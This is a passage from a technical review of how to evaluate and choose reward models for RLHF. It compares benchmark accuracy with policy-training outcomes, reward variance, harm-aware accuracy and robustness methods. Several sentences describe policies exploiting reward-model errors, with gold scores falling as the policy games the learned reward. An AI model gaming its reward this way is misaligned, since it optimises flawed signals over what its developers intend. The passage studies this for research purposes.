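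*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that two judges with almost equal benchmark scores can produce very different training results. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within 0.6 points of each other on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the rewards rose steadily in both runs, but performance on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Poor reasons may have caused the collapse, but a comparison of only two judges can't prove it.

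### Testing reward models where they disagree

Most pairs in a benchmark don't help to choose between two reward models, because both models rank them the same way. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead search for the pairs on which two reward models differ most. They first rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B with rescaled scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, they then look for the prompt and responses with the largest value of

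$$\Big|\big[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)\big] - \big[s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)\big]\Big|.$$

The study compared ten reward models on 1,000 rewritten benchmark prompts, with five responses to each. It used the top ten response pairs for each of the 45 possible pairings of models, which gave 450 test cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better in each case, and its verdicts matched the majority of three researchers in 94.5% of a sample of 200 cases.

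The resulting order differs a lot from RewardBench 2. These are the seven reward models that also appear among the top scores listed by Malik and colleagues:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Share of disputed pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
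| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |

The leader on RewardBench 2 came last of the ten reward models on the disputed pairs, ranking only 24.9% of them correctly. When two models rank a pair in opposite ways, one of them must be wrong, so the average across all ten is 50% however good they are. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the model ranks three quarters of ordinary pairs wrongly.

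Luo and colleagues take the new order as evidence that fixed benchmarks overestimate some reward models. The rule for selecting pairs may also contribute to the new order. Suppose A prefers the first response by 0.60 and B prefers the second by 0.05. Their difference of 0.65 ranks this pair ahead of one where A's gap is 0.25 and B's is 0.30 in the opposite direction, a difference of 0.55. B is almost indifferent on the higher-ranked pair, but it still gets a full error if A is right. The rule therefore favors pairs on which models with generally wide gaps are confident, and those models are probably right more often on such pairs. A few extreme scores can also shrink all of a model's other gaps, because the rescaling uses its highest and lowest scores.

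The disputed pairs might still reveal weaknesses that developers can fix. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. But the six subject scores in their results average 58.0%, which makes the gain 1.2 points.

They didn't train any policies, so nobody knows whether their ranking predicts training results better than a fixed benchmark does. The little evidence available isn't encouraging. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first in their competition, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't improve when Frick and colleagues trained it with that reward model.

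### Choosing for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning

A benchmark score is a reasonable way to shortlist reward models for best-of-N if the benchmark's prompts resemble the ones users will send. To make the final choice without relying on that score, a developer can collect 16 responses to each of a few hundred typical prompts and grade them once. The same graded responses can be used to compare every model on the shortlist because the generator stays the same. This is essentially how Malik and colleagues tested their 113 reward models.

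For reinforcement learning, a benchmark score is useful mainly for rejecting bad reward models. Once a reward model is reasonably good, the evidence suggests that its lineage and training prompts matter more than a few extra points of accuracy. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. This means applying the recipe to a starting model from the policy's own lineage and including the prompts that the policy will train on.

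Trial runs are then the only direct way to compare the remaining candidates. They need a measure of quality that is independent of the reward model, and they should run about as long as the planned training. In the story-writing experiment, the trained reasoning judge would have looked better than the original in a trial that stopped at the peak, but worse in one that ran to step 460.

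## Why can two equally accurate reward models train different policies?

On the same 500 preference pairs, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 82.8% correctly and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B ranked 82.6%, a difference of one pair. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues used each of them to train four small language models and measured the change in gold score:

| Starting policy | Trained with InternLM | Trained with Skywork |
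|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | +0.390 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | +2.203 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | +0.272 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | +0.241 |

After the first policy was trained with the InternLM model, a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to the original policy's less than 1% of the time, compared with 70% after training with the Skywork model. Yet for OLMo, the InternLM model was the best of the 13 reward models in the study.

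The 500 test prompts were also training prompts, so a mismatch in prompts can't explain this. But the test responses came from UltraFeedback, and the InternLM model may have been much less accurate on the policies' own responses. Even a reward model that ranks a policy's own responses perfectly isn't guaranteed to train it well.

### The same order with different gaps

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. They make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average for that prompt and less likely if it scores below. The further the score is from the average, the stronger the push. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it misses this. Razin and colleagues measure the spread with the reward variance:

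$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy to the same prompt.

Suppose a policy gives a good answer half of the time, a fair one half of the time, and gibberish almost never. Two reward models score these responses as follows:

| | Good | Fair | Gibberish | Ranking accuracy | Reward variance |
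|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Reward model B | 1.00 | 0.98 | −1.00 | 100% | 0.0001 |

Both models use the full range from −1 to 1. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable weight per response, the good answer gains on the fair one at a rate proportional to the gap between their scores. Without a KL penalty, training with model B therefore takes 50 times as long as training with model A to make the good answer 90% likely. Model B's large gap between the scores of fair answers and gibberish doesn't help, because the policy hardly ever writes gibberish.

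Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for language models. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average true reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also stops the gradient from growing quickly. In the example, a variance 2,500 times smaller raises this minimum time about 14-fold.

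The result doesn't imply the converse, that high variance makes training fast, but *MMR1* (2025) proves part of it. For a basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. However, that improvement is in the learned reward, which may be wrong.

Razin and colleagues also use the role of variance to prove two further results. At almost any level of accuracy, one reward model can train a policy quickly while another takes arbitrarily long. In the extreme case, the slow one ranks every pair correctly, and the fast one ranks nearly every pair incorrectly but scores one excellent response far above the rest. They also prove that which reward model is better depends on the policy, because a model that gives very different scores to one policy's responses may give almost equal scores to another's.

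None of this affects best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring response however narrow its lead. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

### A perfect ranking that trained slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth from the gold model by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which left the ranking of responses to each prompt intact. The table leaves out two of the mixtures:

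| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold model with shrunken scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold model | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

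The gold score rose much more slowly with the shrunken model than with less accurate ones. Early in training, even the intact gold model did worse than one of the trained reward models. The trained model's advantage was temporary, because the gold score levelled off sooner with trained reward models and could then fall.

Across the six reward models, the gain in gold score after the first stage of training had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and one was perfectly accurate but deliberately weakened. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. In four variants with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.41 for variance and ranged from 0.29 to 0.89 for the average.

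The variances in the table also depend on how the researchers put the reward models on a common scale. They gave each model the same standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, so its reward variance is the share of total variation that lies between responses to the same prompt. That share is about a quarter for the gold model. The rest is variation between prompts, which doesn't help a policy learn which response to prefer. When the researchers instead equalized the average variance within prompts, the correlation with the gain in gold score fell from 0.41 to 0.28 for one of the smaller policies.

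Tests with publicly available reward models give a less tidy picture. In two cases, a pair of them had equal accuracy on the responses of the same starting policy:

| Starting policy | Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 70.0% | 0.405 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-1B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 70.0% | 0.528 | 0.148 |
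| Llama-3.2-1B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 0.562 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 73.7% | 0.600 | 0.320 |

The reward model with the higher variance trained the better Llama policy but the worse Pythia policy. The fourth public reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' responses correctly, and the gold score didn't rise to match.

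### Why not just multiply the scores?

Multiplying every reward score by 10 makes the variance 100 times larger but adds no information. Training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, so when the true gradient is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise. Larger scores amplify the gradient and the noise equally. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling the rewards didn't change the results.

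Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, rescales scores automatically. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows how this can go wrong by treating each score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.04 on two prompts, while true quality has a variance of 1 on the first and 0.01 on the second. Noise then makes up about 4% of the score variance on the first prompt and 80% on the second. The division gives both prompts the same spread, so the mostly random scores count as much as the informative ones.

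With a Bradley–Terry-style reward, leaving out the division improved both the quality and diversity of the policy's responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by deriving a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that scales inversely with the reward variance.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size that is larger where the variance is low. The two views are compatible because the meaning of a small spread depends on the source of the reward. If a grader checks answers against a known solution, a small spread can be a real signal that justifies a larger step, but a learned reward model's small gaps are more likely to be errors.

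### Harmless, helpful and harmful errors

Accuracy also counts every misranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues examine which errors matter by following how a policy gradient method moves probability between responses. In their simplest case, each response has a weight $\theta_y$ that sets its probability, and this weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big),$$

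where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's current average score. Two kinds of error do little damage:

- The response scores below the policy's average. Scoring a bad response −0.9 instead of −0.5 hardly matters, because it loses probability either way. The exception is an excellent response with such a low score.
- The policy almost never writes the response, so $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. This protection weakens with time, because the theorem requires the response to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

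An error can even help. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible responses, of which one is excellent, one mediocre and three poor. The middle rows below use the true rewards, and the last two use a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response as poor:

| | Excellent | Mediocre | Each poor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 50% | 15% |
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
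| Initial change in weight | +0.05 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Reward with the error | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Initial change in weight | +0.095 | −0.05 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response's weight grows eight times as fast as the excellent one's because the policy already writes the mediocre response often. The policy then settles on that response, so its outputs get nearly identical scores and progress stalls. With the erroneous rewards, only the excellent response gains weight. If the excellent response is rare enough at the start, the true rewards can delay progress for an arbitrarily long time.

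Reward variance at the start of training wouldn't have predicted that training is faster with the error than with the true rewards, because the variance is 0.19 with the error and 0.82 with the true rewards. Training with the true rewards is slow because their variance collapses later.

A poor response that scores above the best one can attract the policy permanently, which is the familiar failure. Through the same mechanism, a poor response with only a middling score can also slow the policy's improvement for a long time if the policy initially produces it more often than the best one.

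In a real language model, making one response more likely also affects similar ones, and the theory allows for this. If the mediocre response resembles the excellent one, making it more likely can also make the excellent one more likely, so giving the mediocre response a low score may do harm.

In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, each prompt included two extra instructions, such as starting with a verb and making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When the policy got half the reward for each instruction it followed, it learned only the easier one. When it was rewarded only for following both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs, partial rewards worked well even though one instruction was much easier at first.

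### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the first kind of harmless error into a new metric. For preference pairs, harm-aware accuracy is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in S} \mathbb{1}\Big[r(x,y_r) < \max\big\{r(x,y_c),\, \bar{r}(x)\big\}\Big],$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average score of ten responses from the starting policy. Suppose a reward model gives the better response 0.1 and the worse one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts an error. If the policy's average is 0.5, harm-aware accuracy counts the pair as correct, because training will make both responses less likely. If the average is 0.2, the pair is an error again, so the result depends on the policy. The metric is too lenient when the better response is excellent, since the policy will then learn to avoid it.

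The researchers trained each of the four policies with 13 reward models on about 10,000 prompts, three times per combination. ArmoRM was again the gold model and labelled all the test pairs. These are the Spearman correlations with the gain in gold score, calculated from the published results:

| Starting policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts |
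|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama policies, where it would have picked the best of the 13 reward models. Picking by ordinary accuracy would have lost 26% and 18% of the best possible gain. For OLMo, picking by harm-aware accuracy would have lost 22%, compared with 16% for ordinary accuracy. Every correlation for harm-aware accuracy was below 0.4 before rounding, and with only 13 reward models, even 0.4 could be due to chance. The metric also would not have revealed the problem with the InternLM model, which scored 85.0% for the policy it ruined, while the Skywork model scored 85.2%.

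Giving more weight to pairs whose responses the policy was likely to write didn't reliably help. The choice of prompts made a bigger difference, as the correlations for RewardBench 2 show. The results were similar with a different gold model and a different set of prompts, each tested on one policy.

### Would testing on the policy's own responses be enough?

Testing on the policy's own responses reveals some bad reward models. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback responses but not on the policy's own trained policies poorly and tended to let them exploit the reward models' errors. But the gold model with shrunken scores would be 100% accurate on any such test, and the public reward models with equal accuracy on the policy's responses still produced different gains. This fits Wen and colleagues' earlier finding that test responses don't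 need to come from the policy's model.

Lai and colleagues found that accuracy only weakly predicted training results for judges that write out their reasoning. A score that also checks the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on HelpSteer3.

A developer can measure the spread with little compute and no labels by sampling ten responses to each of a few hundred training prompts and scoring them with every candidate reward model. A very small spread within prompts is a warning sign, but a large one doesn't mean the reward model is good, as RM-Gemma-2B shows. A small spread also can't explain a collapse like the one with the InternLM model, because it slows training down, whereas a falling gold score means that the reward model is favouring worse responses.

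The evidence comes from policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters and mostly from a single gold model. The theorems assume exact gradients, and the ones comparing how quickly reward models train a policy also assume much simpler policies than real language models. The training runs were also short, which favours reward models that produce quick gains. Accuracy probably matters more in longer runs. Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score with less drift from the starting policy, which gives the policy less opportunity to find responses the reward model overrates.

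## What makes a reward model lose less accuracy under shift?

Developers can try to make a reward model more robust by changing how it computes its scores, adding a term to its training loss, or choosing different responses to train it on. Most of the methods tested so far need no new human labels. A method that gives higher accuracy on unfamiliar pairs doesn't always lose less accuracy under shift, because it may also give higher accuracy on familiar pairs.

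### Scalar-head and implicit reward models

Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that implicit reward models were less accurate than scalar-head ones under both of the shifts they tested. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues looked for the cause. They trained both types from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same pairs. These are the average accuracies:

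| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar-head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs with paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
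| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The difference is clearest after training on mathematics. On solutions from another benchmark, the scalar-head models remained almost perfectly accurate, while the implicit models did barely better than chance.

After training on chat, the scalar-head models were more accurate than the implicit models on reworded responses, but their accuracy also fell more, by 8.7 points compared with 4.4. The scalar-head models kept 65% of their margin over chance and the implicit models kept 70%, so most of the implicit models' disadvantage was already there on familiar data. Razin and colleagues argue that even familiar test pairs express similar content to the training pairs in different words, which would lower an implicit model's accuracy.

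One explanation for the difference in accuracy under shift is how each type of reward model computes its reward. An implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact words in a response. Suppose a language model answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time, and training raises "Yes" to 80%. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so "Sure" might fall to 15%. The implicit reward for "Sure" (with $\beta = 1$) is then $\ln(0.15/0.40) = -0.98$, even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes" here.

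A scalar-head model scores a response from its internal representation $h$. If training changes only the added layer, one training pair changes the score of a new response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ by an amount proportional to

$$h(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) \cdot \big(h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r)\big).$$

Training raises a scalar-head reward model's score for a new response if that response's representation is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Training on "Yes" as the chosen response can therefore also raise the score for "Sure". For one-word responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on words that weren't in its training responses, while a scalar-head model can rank them correctly.

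They also tested the explanation with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and the ones that agreed were always the better ones. Both types of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the responses, the scalar-head models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Accuracy that far below chance means training had pushed the paraphrases' rewards in the wrong direction.

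Implicit models can learn to rank answers without learning to write them. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that they have to learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognizing them. The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the scalar-head models, yet they couldn't produce a single valid route.

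It is still unclear why the implicit models did 10 points better on mathematics and code after training on chat. Format may have contributed, because right and wrong solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs present the final answer differently.

These results are all for ranking accuracy. Choosing one type over the other requires no extra labels. The scalar-head models also produced wider score gaps relative to the overall spread of their scores, which should make policy training faster if the rankings are right.

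### Scalar-head models and judges

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared scalar-head models with judges trained on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a general preference dataset. The judges read both responses and answered with a single letter, without written reasoning. The paper's own judge, also called GRAM, goes through an additional training stage.

| Starting model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
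|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar-head | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar-head, regularized | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Judge | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Scalar-head | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Scalar-head, regularized | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Judge | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
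| Llama-3.2-3B | GRAM | 70.6% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

Every model scored higher on the two unfamiliar tests than on the familiar one, so the unfamiliar tests must be easier or have cleaner labels. Only comparisons between models on the same test are informative. The ordinary judges were 2.5 to 3 points less accurate than the scalar-head models on familiar pairs but 1 to 6 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

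Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that a scalar-head model overfits because its training task is too simple for a large language model, while a judge's longer and more varied input forces it to learn something more general. The judge also receives both responses at once, unlike a scalar-head model, and the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the first.

GRAM first learns to write two different responses to each prompt, which requires no preference labels. It then learns to choose between responses, with a loss that discourages extreme confidence. If $d$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong letter, the loss is

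$$-\log \sigma(d) + \epsilon d, \qquad \epsilon = 0.1.$$

The second term makes the loss lowest at $d = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, where the judge is 90% confident, whereas without it a wider gap would always lower the loss. Adding this term, called label smoothing, raised the ordinary judges' accuracy on RewardBench by less than 1 point. GRAM scored more than 4 points above the judges trained with label smoothing, so the unlabelled stage matters much more than the change to the loss.

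The unlabelled stage helps most when its responses resemble those the reward model will rank. With 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, an ordinary reward model reached 56.5% accuracy on summaries. Adding an unlabelled stage raised this to 67.4% when the stage contained no summaries and to 74.7% when it contained only summaries. Developers can therefore prepare for a known shift by collecting unlabelled responses of the new kind, which is much cheaper than labelling them.

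The gains also appeared in best-of-N sampling. A separate reward model, trained on preferences suited to the test prompts, scored the responses that each model selected. With the ordinary models, these scores began to fall beyond a KL divergence of 3, or about 54 responses per prompt. GRAM reduced this decline.

### Regularization and ensembles

The regularized models in the table use a method from Yang and colleagues (2024). A scalar-head model trained only to rank responses can lose general knowledge of language that would help it with unfamiliar text. Their method adds an ordinary text-generation loss during training so that the model's internal representations remain useful for generating text as well as scoring it.

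Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, compare this method with others on RewardBench, partly by reprinting results from the original paper. All the reward models started from Gemma-2B and learned from Unified-Feedback:

| Training method | 40,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| Label smoothing | 61.1% | 72.1% |
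| Ensemble | 65.2% | 69.3% |
| Regularized, original results | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Regularized, new run | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Regularized, with consistency term | 75.8% | 75.7% |

Regularization helped more than a tenfold increase in training data did. Both runs of the regularized model, trained on 40,000 pairs, beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The two runs with 40,000 pairs differ by 3.5 points, mostly because accuracy on safety pairs was 65.4% in one and 80.8% in the other. In the GRAM experiments, regularization raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.3 points but lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's by 1.6. Regularization therefore needs testing on each new starting model.

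The consistency term, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, uses the scores of unfinished responses and needs no new labels. If a response begins "The capital of France is", the next word is predictable and adds little information, so the score before "Paris" should be close to the score after it. The term pushes the two scores together, most strongly where the next word is most predictable. It added 2.5 to 2.8 points, less than the difference between the two regularized runs with 40,000 pairs. Zhou and colleagues also report that it improved results in best-of-N and from policies trained with DPO.

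An ensemble combines the scores of several separately trained reward models. This gained only 0.7 and 1.1 points, probably because the models tend to make the same mistakes. If each of $k$ models has an error with standard deviation $s$, and any two of these errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has standard deviation

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}.$$

Averaging the scores of three reward models that are each 75% accurate would raise accuracy to 88% if their errors were independent, but only to about 76% if their errors had a correlation of 0.9. Models trained on the same pairs are likely to be wrong about the same unfamiliar responses, so averaging may do little to correct the errors that shift causes.

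An ensemble needs no new labels, but each additional model takes more compute for training and scoring. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging the models' weights instead, which leaves only one model to run.

### Training on the policy's own responses

Even with better training methods, the responses in the training data still differ from those the policy writes. Singh and colleagues showed that judges became more accurate on newer generators after retraining on those generators' responses. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether matching the judge's training data to the policy also produces a better policy.

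Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and their judges started from Qwen3-32B. One judge learned to grade responses from the policy before its training, one learned from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one from the stronger Qwen3-8B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the responses as right or wrong. Each judge then trained a copy of the policy on 3,000 mathematics problems without seeing the right answers:

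| Judge used to train the policy | Policy's average on five mathematics competitions |
|---|---|
| No policy training | 35.2% |
| Untrained judge | 41.9% |
| Trained on Llama-3.1-8B responses | 41.1% |
| Trained on Qwen3-8B responses | 40.4% |
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 43.4% |

All three trained judges became more accurate on new responses from the same source as their training data, but only the judge trained on the policy's own responses produced a better policy than the untrained judge did. The other two judges' policies still improved by more than 5 points, but they ended up about the same as the untrained judge's policy or slightly worse.

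Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that what those two judges learned didn't carry over to the policy's responses. Measuring every judge's accuracy on the same set of those responses would test this directly, but they report each judge's accuracy on its own kind of data.

The matched judge's advantage is also less certain than the averages suggest, because it comes mostly from one competition, HMMT24, where its policy scored 33.3% and the untrained judge's scored 26.7%. Across the other four competitions, the average difference is only 0.3 points, while the mismatched judges' policies still trail the untrained judge's by about 1 point. The results are therefore stronger evidence that training a judge on mismatched responses hurts than that training it on matched responses helps.

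The matched judge required 18,774 examples, all labelled by GPT-OSS-120B rather than people. Collecting this many labels is practical if a stronger model can grade the responses reliably. The judge must also be capable enough to benefit from training. When Qwen3-1.7B learned to judge its own responses, its accuracy hardly changed, and the policy's average fell from 38.8% with the untrained judge to 37.8%.

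Written reasoning doesn't make every judge useful. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge raised the policy's average only to 35.7%, slightly below the 36.0% achieved with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar-head model of the same size.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Because the best-fitting reward model can change with the policy, the 2025 method by Ackermann and colleagues retrains it on the original comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a pair is

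$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the responses. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times as much in training. If it is half as likely to write each, the pair counts a quarter as much.

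With enough data, this gives the same result as training on labelled pairs from the current policy. In practice, a long response's probability can change by an enormous factor, so a few pairs could dominate training. In the language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 and limited them further. A pair that has become a million times as likely then counts only about 1% more, so the correction is very weak.

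The researchers trained each policy in two or three stages. Between stages, they retrained the reward model and replaced the frozen copy of the policy in the KL penalty with the latest policy. For a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarized Reddit posts, a gold model rated its summaries above reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% after ordinary PPO. The improvement was smaller for a chatbot built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

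Another experiment helps to separate the two changes:

| Training method for the summarization policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a new frozen copy | 67.5% |
| New frozen copy and reweighted reward model, two stages | 68.6% |
| New frozen copy and reweighted reward model, three stages | 71.7% |

Replacing the frozen copy accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Each row is a single run. Elsewhere in the paper, the method's win rates varied by 2 to 3 points between repeated runs, so the 1.1 points that reweighting added with two stages could be due to chance.

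Ackermann and colleagues show improved ranking accuracy only in their toy problem, where they used the full weights. For language models, they show gains in policy quality. Their method needs no new labels or responses, but it requires the probability of each old response under the policy that generated it. This usually rules out preference data from other developers' models.

### Letting the reward model label its own training data

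*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, a method that updates the reward model during policy training without outside labels. SAVE adds a second output to the reward model that estimates the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. When the policy writes several responses, SAVE treats those well above this estimate as good and those well below it as bad. It ignores the ones in between, but ignores fewer of them as training proceeds. The reward model then learns to score the good responses higher and the bad ones lower.

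The starting point was a scalar-head Skywork model with 3 billion parameters. The table compares SAVE, using two different policies, with further training on existing preference pairs:

| Benchmark | Original | More training on existing pairs | SAVE with Qwen2.5-3B | SAVE with Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.0% | 93.1% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.7% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
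| RM-Bench | 80.0% | 80.6% | 82.1% | 82.3% |
| PPE, human votes | 68.4% | 68.5% | 67.5% | 68.6% |
| PPE, checkable questions | 70.7% | 71.0% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| JudgeBench | 69.2% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 71.4% |
| Average | 76.0% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The gains are small, and agreement with human votes fell slightly with the weaker policy. SAVE can't easily correct confident mistakes, because the labels come from the reward model itself. If the model scores a bad response far above the average, the next update raises that score further. The method is also sensitive to how it estimates the average. A version that used the actual average of each group of responses lowered benchmark accuracy to about 69%.

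None of the six benchmarks measures accuracy on the policy's current responses, so they don't show whether SAVE keeps the reward model accurate as the policy changes. With Qwen3-4B frozen, the average still reached 76.5%, and most of the gap to 77.3% comes from JudgeBench.

SAVE also improved the policies. It required more computing but no new labels. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen3-4B won 31.9% of comparisons before training and 30.2% after training with the original reward model. Updating the reward model alongside the policy raised this to 33.5%. A fresh policy trained with the finished reward model reached 33.9%, and it also did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2, another test of general requests. This suggests that the benefit seems to come from a modest general improvement in the reward model. If it came mainly from keeping the reward model matched to a particular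 policy, the policy trained alongside it should have done better than the fresh one.
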